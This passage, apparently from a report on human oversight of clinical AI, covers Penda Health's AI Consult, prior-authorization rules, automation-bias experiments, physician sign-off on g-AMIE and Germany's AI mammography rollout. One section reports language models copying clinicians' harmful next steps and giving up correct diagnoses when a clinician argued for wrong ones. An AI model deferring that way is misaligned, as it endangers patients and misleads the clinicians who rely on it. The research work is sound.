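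### An AI that checks the clinician

The newest figures on overrides come from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In its AI Consult tool, the clinician makes the decision and a language model checks it and generates the alerts, which reverses the arrangement considered so far. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree.

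*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. The model returns one of three colours.

| Colour | The AI's assessment | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
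| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

A clinician who has acknowledged a red alert can still leave the decision unchanged, so red is an interruption and not a hard stop.

At Penda, missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because the clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too. These requests for more history were reasonable, but there were so many that Penda relaxed the threshold.

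Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half the clinicians at each clinic. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

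The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, so many errors remained. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was only 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the comparison between the groups is more reliable because the same blinded panel rated both.

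The alerts had little effect until Penda persuaded clinicians to act on them. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where clinicians couldn't see the AI's output. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

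The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the AI ran many checks.

### Why green is not a pass

Judging by the physicians' ratings, a clinic should not use the colours as a gate that lets every green decision through without further review.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
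| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours ranked the visits by risk, but a third of the treatment plans that the AI marked green still contained an error. The colours did not help predict errors in the choice of tests, where the error rate was about 30% in every group.

One of the cases AI Consult missed resembles that of the pregnant lisinopril patient. A clinician prescribed a drug that is contraindicated in the first trimester, and the tool did not suggest a safer one. A fixed rule could have caught this error if the record showed the pregnancy, so a clinic that uses such a model should keep its hard stops for known contraindications.

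Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm, but they found two deaths that the alerts might have helped prevent. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have access to the tool and could not see the several red alerts the AI produced. The other was an infant with low blood oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. Red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

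### The randomised trial of AI Consult

The later trial did not confirm that fewer recorded errors lead to healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event.

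Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the AI were 0.77 times those in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The AI group did slightly worse before adjustment and better after it, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. The adjusted estimate is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

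The team designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The AI group again had better records and more appropriate treatment plans. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts, which may have weakened the effect. Some patients probably did benefit. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect if the tool had not double-checked her work.

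Agweyu and colleagues also asked a panel of family physicians to examine 1,000 red alerts. The panel considered the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Clinicians had rejected the advice outright only 232 times, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases they had followed some or all of it. A clinic that counted only outright rejections would have missed most of the responses its own experts judged unjustified.

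These figures can support firmer alerts, since clinicians ignored a lot of good advice. But if clinicians had been forced to follow every red alert, about 42 in 1,000 of those alerts would have led to care that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate. One clinician in the earlier study complained that the AI flagged injections as an error even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Nobody can check a language model's alerts in advance, as a pharmacist can check a written rule, so they are better suited to prompting a second look than to blocking treatment.

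### Insurance rules that reserve refusals for people

Health insurers also use gates. In a process called prior authorization, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Some American rules let software help with these decisions but require a person to make or confirm every refusal. A refusal denies coverage without forbidding the treatment, though many patients cannot have it unless the insurer pays.

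The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) states that AI and other software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse a request on those grounds. That person must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

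Lawyers can disagree about whether software may approve a request alone. The ban lists denying, delaying and modifying requests, but not approving them. But the next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, and Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read this as requiring a professional for approvals too. That sentence refers back to a provision that covers only denials and modifications, which suggests that software may approve requests alone, but an insurer that relies on this reading takes a legal risk.

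In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-state pilot called WISeR in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Private companies use AI and clinical staff to review requests for selected services prone to waste or fraud. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria before the company can refuse it. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* repeats this requirement for "every non-affirmation" (refusal). The guide does not require this for approvals.

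| | California's SB 1120 | Medicare's WISeR |
|---|---|---|
| Who refuses | A licensed professional decides | A licensed clinician or clinical reviewer confirms |
| Time limit | Five business days, or 72 hours if urgent, once the insurer has the information it needs | Normally three days, or two if urgent |
| Missing information | The insurer must state what is missing and when it expects to decide | The company may refuse the request, or dismiss it if basic details are missing |
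| Way to object | The refusal must give a direct telephone number for the professional responsible | The doctor can resubmit without limit and ask to speak to a clinician |

California's telephone number provides the kind of appeal route that the Philadelphia trial lacked. The law also prevents an insurer from ending treatment already under way until it has told the treating doctor and they have agreed on a suitable plan. WISeR handles insufficient information less carefully, because a dismissal involves no review of medical necessity but may leave the patient waiting as long as a refusal would.

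### Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals

These rules make sense because an insurer's wrongful refusal can deprive a patient of treatment that a doctor considers necessary, while a wrongful approval mostly wastes money, though it may also lead to an unnecessary procedure.

Suppose a wrongful approval has a loss of 5, a wrongful refusal 50 and a review 2. By the formulas for the two thresholds, software should approve requests that are more than 60% likely to be justified, refuse those below 4% and send the rest to a person. If software is not allowed to refuse requests, those below 4% also go to a person. This adds a loss of at most 2 per request, which is small given the protection it provides against a badly calibrated system.

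For a prescription gate, unlike an insurer's, an unsafe pass is the worse mistake, so the gate in the renewal example passes a recommendation only above 98%. An insurer's software also approves treatment that a doctor has already chosen, while an AI may renew a prescription without anyone else considering the renewal. A hospital that copied the insurance rules would let software act alone in cases where a mistake could injure someone. It should still adopt the insurance rules' protections for refusals, particularly for drugs that are dangerous to stop.

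Who pays for each mistake also matters. WISeR companies earn a share of the estimated savings when they refuse a request. They lose the payment if the doctor later succeeds on resubmission or appeal, and CMS reduces payments for inaccurate or late decisions. They can also earn only one payment per patient for each service. However, a company may keep its payment for a wrongful refusal that nobody contests and no audit detects.

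Early reports suggest that a mandatory human review does not by itself make refusals fair or prompt. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March 2026 about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. Doctors and patients described errors and delays in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages of government records, which Cohen's employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had sued to obtain. Complaints like these can reveal serious problems, but not how common wrongful refusals are.

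The pilot has reduced use of the services it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months. Compared with other states, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the pilot. The data included patients who were not in Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

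Such a fall could come from stopping useless procedures, refusing useful ones, or doctors deciding that a request is no longer worth the paperwork. CMS plans regular audits of the companies' decisions. To measure both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, the auditors would have to re-examine a random sample of all decisions, including refusals that nobody appealed.

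## Experiments on the people who review

The Medicare and California rules rely on a clinician to notice when software would wrongly refuse a treatment. A gate relies on the same ability whenever it sends a case to human review. To measure this ability, researchers give clinicians AI advice that is sometimes wrong and count how many errors they miss.

### Ear images read with and without AI

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. The main question was whether the ear had a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The clinicians first read the images without AI, and three months later read them again in a different order, with the AI's answer but no confidence score or explanation. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images.

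| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when their first diagnosis had differed | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct when they rejected it | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

In the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times, and the clinician accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of those cases. With AI, the clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

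In 13 of those 46, the AI had disagreed with the clinician's first diagnosis and may have misled them. In the other 33, the clinician had given the right diagnosis and the AI then displayed the same one, so its advice gave them no reason to change. Yi and colleagues attribute these reversals to the clinicians' inconsistency over the three months. The clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image, and a "changed" diagnosis only means that the clinician gave a different answer in the second session.

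Inconsistency probably explains some of the 384 corrections too, but it cannot explain most of them, because random changes go in both directions and overall accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. Practice may also have contributed, since everyone did the unaided reading first. A group that read the images twice without AI would have shown how much practice helped.

All three groups did worse with AI than the AI did alone. The published counts imply that the clinicians corrected between 33 and 49 of the AI's 65 wrong answers (five images, each read by 13 people), but gave a wrong diagnosis in 97 to 113 cases where the AI was right. On these images, passing every AI answer would have caused fewer errors than human review. However, the comparison favours the AI because the same two ear specialists labelled the training and test images, and the team dropped every image on which the two disagreed, which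 probably removed many of the hard ones.

### Deliberately wrong advice

An AI that is right 95% of the time gives reviewers few errors to catch, so other researchers plant errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. In both groups, about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

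Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group (adjusted difference 14.0 points, 95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy to below its level without AI.

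Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A wrong rating on this scale does not always mean a missed cancer.

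Reviewers also miss errors in written drafts. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not address the errors adequately, a miss rate of 65–75%. In the renewal example, human review stopped being worthwhile for any case once the reviewer approved about 73% of unsafe recommendations.

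One possible remedy is to hide the AI's low-confidence answers from reviewers. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists made 920 AI-assisted readings of tissue slides and missed the diagnosis in 35 of them. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35. These 19 shared errors came from six cases, and the AI had given all six a low confidence score. In four of the six, pathologists had found the cancer when they read the slides without AI. A gate that withheld low-confidence answers might have prevented some of these misses.

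Another approach is to warn the reviewer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the planted-error design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the team derived from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9), roughly half the drop that wrong advice caused in the earlier trial. The warning would fail if all three models made the same error.

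### A physician signs off on everything

Google tested an arrangement in which the patient hears no diagnosis or plan until a physician has approved it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews the patient by text. The steps are as follows:

1. One AI agent asks the questions. A second agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice.
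2. The system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A primary care physician reads the note and the message next to the full transcript and can edit both.
4. The physician either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario was run once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of them was allowed to give advice. The overseeing physicians did not know who had done the interview. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians rated its diagnoses and plans above those of both human groups. Oversight took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

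Independent physicians judged that the overseeing physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The diagnoses had room for improvement, since an automated rater scored the leading diagnosis as correct in only 81.7% of the g-AMIE scenarios. The overseeing physicians consistently corrected details that the AI had invented, which they could check against the transcript. They also often added tests or more urgent care.

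These results probably understate what a physician could contribute in a clinic, because the overseeing physicians could not question the patient themselves. Several said they wanted more ways to make contact or arrange urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues also doubt that the usual standards for judging clinical notes suit notes written by AI. The sign-off ensures that a physician sees every diagnosis before the patient does, but the physicians found reviewing hard work, partly because the AI's notes were long.

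### When errors are rare

Mistakes appeared in 3 of 6, 12 of 40 or 4 of 18 recommendations in the planted-error experiments. In a clinic with a good AI system, reviewers might encounter one in several hundred. People searching for something miss it disproportionately often when it is rare, and *The message matters* cites evidence that this happens to expert mammogram readers as well as laboratory volunteers. Trust makes the problem worse, because people check an automated system less as its failure rate drops, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

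A second reviewer may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced both kinds of error. It did not reduce misses in one experiment where only 10% of items were targets, because each person missed more than half of them. For example, if three independent reviewers each miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses 65%. If any one of them can stop the case, only 22% of errors get through, but false alarms increase.

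This gives a hospital a further reason to pass the safest cases. The cases that System B sent to review were twice as likely to be unsafe as the average case. Reviewers who meet errors more often may catch a larger share of them, a benefit that the threshold formulas leave out. Over-escalation has the opposite effect because it fills the queue with sound recommendations. No experiment described here tested this on a medical gate. A hospital could test it by planting known errors among the cases for review, as long as it reliably removed them before they could affect a patient.

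### The effort of correcting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

Clinicians can spend a lot of effort correcting drafts. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which concluded that AI-drafted replies often take more work to edit than they save.

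Doctors vary widely in how much they edit AI drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on 960 AI-written visit notes. Doctors left 14.9% of them untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A low figure does not prove carelessness, because an untouched note may have been accurate and some specialties need more changes than others, but a hospital can still use low figures to decide whose notes to check first.

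### Whose opinion comes first

If seeing the AI's answer draws reviewers towards it, they could record their own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the methods that earlier research found to reduce over-reliance. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if physicians answer before or after seeing the AI's opinion, in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and the difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance.

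On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians did 8.9 points better when the AI went first. This supports showing the AI's answer first less strongly than it seems to, because the AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures) and the team planted no errors, so following it usually helped. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that experts may also give little weight to a recommendation that arrives after they have formed a judgement. That tendency is a drawback when the AI is very accurate, but it protects against a poor one. A gate sends people the cases where the AI's answer is in doubt, so the reviewer should normally answer first.

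The clinician can also influence the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered before using the AI then pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had not done so.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. The clinicians' opinions were scripted rather than given in live conversation. In one version, the models received an expert's list of possible diagnoses that included the correct one. They then named the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, on average, than when they worked alone, partly because they copied it from the list.

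In another version, the list omitted the correct diagnosis. The models named that diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, but the effect ranged from almost none for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. The misleading script also proposed harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. Over 20 runs of each case, the models repeated an average of 58.4% of the mildly harmful steps and 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones at least once.

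Lopez and colleagues found two simple measures that helped. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the share of potentially fatal steps to 5.3% and retained 73.1% of the helpful steps. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning recovered most or all of the lost diagnostic accuracy in the three models tested, without reducing the benefit of expert input. The statement was less reliable against the most dangerous steps, which GPT-5 continued to repeat.

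Arguing with the model is a poor way to find out who is right. GPT-4o always switched to the correct diagnosis when a scripted clinician argued for it, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning resisted both kinds of argument, and switched to the correct diagnosis in only about a quarter of cases when the clinician argued for it. If an AI agrees with a reviewer whose opinion it has already seen, the agreement adds little evidence. The software should therefore save the AI's answer before the AI sees the reviewer's opinion, and show that answer to reviewers only after they have given their own.

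### Who gets the blame

Reviewers also have to consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool rates it highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's answer may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means extra documentation and, if the AI was right, possible liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis.

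Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people judge such decisions. The 2,808 participants were American adults, German adults and German physicians. The American adults could serve on a jury, and German courts rely on physicians as experts. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The versions differed in whether the hospital's AI recommended the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and in whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

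| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper misprints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07. All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it received statistically equivalent ratings. American adults and German physicians judged the nonstandard dose more leniently if the AI had recommended it.

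Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. But the same result is a concern for human review, because a reviewer who sees that the usual treatment is wrong for a particular patient risks the most blame by overruling an AI that recommends it. The effect is modest, with differences of less than one point and every average on the favourable side of the scale. The experiment also used a single story in which the patient always came to harm. In practice, a reviewer who rightly rejects bad advice usually prevents the harm, which leaves no grounds for a lawsuit.

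### Is human review a flawed safeguard?

Toro-Tobon argues that relying on a clinician to catch the AI's errors shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time. A Lancet article summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop* (2026) similarly argues that review often becomes cursory approval. Medical Economics reports the more radical argument that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor tends to make the results worse. The ear study fits this claim. In Everett and colleagues' study, the AI alone also scored higher than physicians using it, but the difference could be due to chance.

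In other studies, review clearly helped. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with brittle bones. On the 86 occasions when at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right 76 times. This shows that specialists can resist wrong advice, but the count leaves out errors that most of the radiologists accepted, and few clinics can have five radiologists read one X-ray.

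Evidence from ordinary care is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not receive one, so they do not seem to have copied the AI's conclusions. The comparison does not show whether they would have caught a serious error.

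Reviewers seem to do best when they can check the AI against something other than its own output. A doctor editing an AI-written note remembers the consultation, and the physicians overseeing g-AMIE could check the transcript to see whether a symptom was invented. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* calls clinicians' oversight of AI-written notes a fragile safeguard, partly for this reason. A gate should therefore show the reviewer the original evidence and what is missing or in doubt, rather than a finished recommendation to approve.

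The argument for removing the doctor relies on averages over all cases. An AI can be better overall and still be worse than a pathologist on the six cases where it has little confidence, so the hospital needs to compare the two on the cases that would go to review.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. A reviewer who meets all four may still miss most errors, so a hospital should also test its reviewers on cases with known errors before relying on their reviews.

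## Gates in use in breast screening and prescribing

In ordinary care, reviewers' software, habits and workloads affect how a gate works. Germany's breast screening programme and a prescription pilot in Utah provide evidence from gates in daily use. In the published results from both, a human still checked every case, but the developers of both systems want to remove some of those checks.

### The German screening rollout

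*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* presents PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women who attended screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from Vara, whose gate Leibig and colleagues had simulated on recorded exams. Two radiologists independently read each exam, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

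An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists reported it in Vara's viewer, which tagged exams that the AI classified as clearly normal. As in the simulation, a safety-net warning appeared if a radiologist called an exam normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious. The radiologist could accept or reject the warning.

| AI group (260,739 exams) | Tagged normal | Safety-net warning shown |
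|---|---|---|
| Exams | 154,891 (59.4%) | 2,233 (0.9%) |
| Radiologists' response | Sent 8,032 to the consensus conference | Accepted 1,077 warnings |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 1% | 38% |

The safety net was a good use of the radiologists' time, since more than a third of the recalls that followed an accepted warning found a cancer. The team counts all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 women whose radiologists rejected the warning had cancer. The team plans to look at those cases after two to three years.

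Every exam tagged normal still went to human review. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these exams, compared with 30 seconds on exams without a tag or warning. Normal exams are easier to read, which would explain some of the difference, but the tag may also have made readers less careful. In the AI group, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 exams tagged normal. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the viewer, they found 2.3 per 10,000 exams that the AI had classed as normal (25 cancers in 107,164 exams).

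This difference is only just larger than chance would explain. Radiologists also chose their own viewer, and may have switched to the other one for exams that looked suspicious. But if the tag caused the difference, that would be automation bias in a programme where two people read every exam.

### Radiologists who switched viewers

Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the exams tagged normal, then went back to their usual software for the rest. One reason was that, for part of the study, Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four views at once, a feature that helps with suspicious exams. Another was that consensus conferences ran more smoothly when all the readers had annotated the exams in the same viewer.

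The team calls this reading-behaviour bias. It moved healthy women into the AI group and women with cancer into the control group, so a simple comparison of the two groups would understate how many cancers radiologists found with AI. The team had not expected the bias and had to change its analysis plan.

The new plan used overlap weighting. For each set of radiologists and each tag, the team estimated the probability e that an exam would be in the AI group. Each AI exam received a weight of 1 − e and each control exam a weight of e. Suppose a pair of radiologists used Vara's viewer for 90 of 100 exams tagged normal. Each of those 90 has a weight of 0.1, and each of the other 10 has a weight of 0.9, so both groups count as 9 exams. A pair that always used the viewer for such exams contributes almost nothing, because it has no control exams for comparison.

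| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment raises the estimated gain in detection from about 8% to 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and changes the recall rate from 16% higher with AI to 2.5% lower. Adjusting for age and breast density as well did not change the gain in detection, and a placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect, found almost no effect.

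Still, weighting can only correct for differences the team recorded, and a radiologist might have switched viewers for unrecorded reasons. The MASAI trial, which assigned women at random, also found more cancers with AI support, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so the health benefit is probably smaller than the increase in detection suggests.

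### If nobody had read the normal exams

The PRAIM study also calculated what would have happened if every exam tagged normal had passed without a radiologist. Compared with the control group, detection would still have been 16.7% higher, recalls 15.0% lower and the number of readings 56.7% lower. As in the AITIC trial, the higher detection came from exams that radiologists still read.

The tagged exams alone are a better test of the pass. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 exams that the AI classed as normal, or 1.7 per 10,000. This rate is a minimum, because PRAIM has not yet counted interval cancers. AITIC's rate for ordinary mammography was 1.9 per 10,000 but was based on only two cancers, so PRAIM makes an error rate of this size much more believable, although the two studies used different software.

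PRAIM also provides a strong argument for unread passes. Of the 1,905 women in the AI group whom radiologists recalled despite a normal tag, 1,885 did not have cancer. Reading the exams tagged normal therefore caused about 94 false alarms for each cancer found. Even a programme with plenty of radiologists would have to decide whether one earlier diagnosis is worth that many unnecessary recalls. Many might decide it is, since a false alarm usually means extra scans and some anxious days, but these recalls belong in the table of losses along with the radiologists' time.

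### A European certificate for unread mammograms

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that its system had received a CE mark for "autonomous triage" in organised breast screening. A CE mark allows a company to sell a medical device in the European Union. The system is allowed to report exams without a radiologist reading them if it classes them as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read every other exam. Vara describes this as a world first for breast imaging. The company Oxipit already had a similar mark for chest X-rays.

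The certificate permits a true pass but does not require any programme to use one. Adoption depends on national guidelines, and Vara does not expect screening programmes to start using it immediately.

The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that PRAIM, which Vara cites as an important part of the evidence, tested double reading with AI support, not letting AI pass exams that no radiologist reads. MedTech Dive adds that Vara funded the study. The calculation for unread exams partly addresses the first objection, but it assumes that two radiologists read the remaining exams. The certificate requires only one, so a programme that left AI-passed exams unread and had one radiologist read the rest would be using an arrangement that PRAIM did not test.

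Vara attributes the certification largely to its monitoring system, ATMON, which tracks changes in X-ray equipment, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. This is a sensible safeguard against the kind of failure Shakir and colleagues found with smartphone photographs, where the pass share changed sharply.

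ATMON would have more trouble detecting a gradual rise in wrong passes. Over all of PRAIM, a typical site screened about 40,000 women and found about 250 cancers. If the AI began to miss three times as many cancers among the exams it passed, the site would find about 8 fewer, and the total often varies by more than that by chance. Detection and recall rates therefore cannot show that the passes are safe.

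*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends that radiologists read a random sample of the images that an AI has passed. Vara's announcements do not mention such a sample. At PRAIM's rate, radiologists would have to read nearly 6,000 passed breast screening exams to find one cancer, so sampling would give results slowly. A programme would also need to link its records to a cancer registry and count interval cancers among the women whose exams nobody read.

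### British rules on unread chest X-rays

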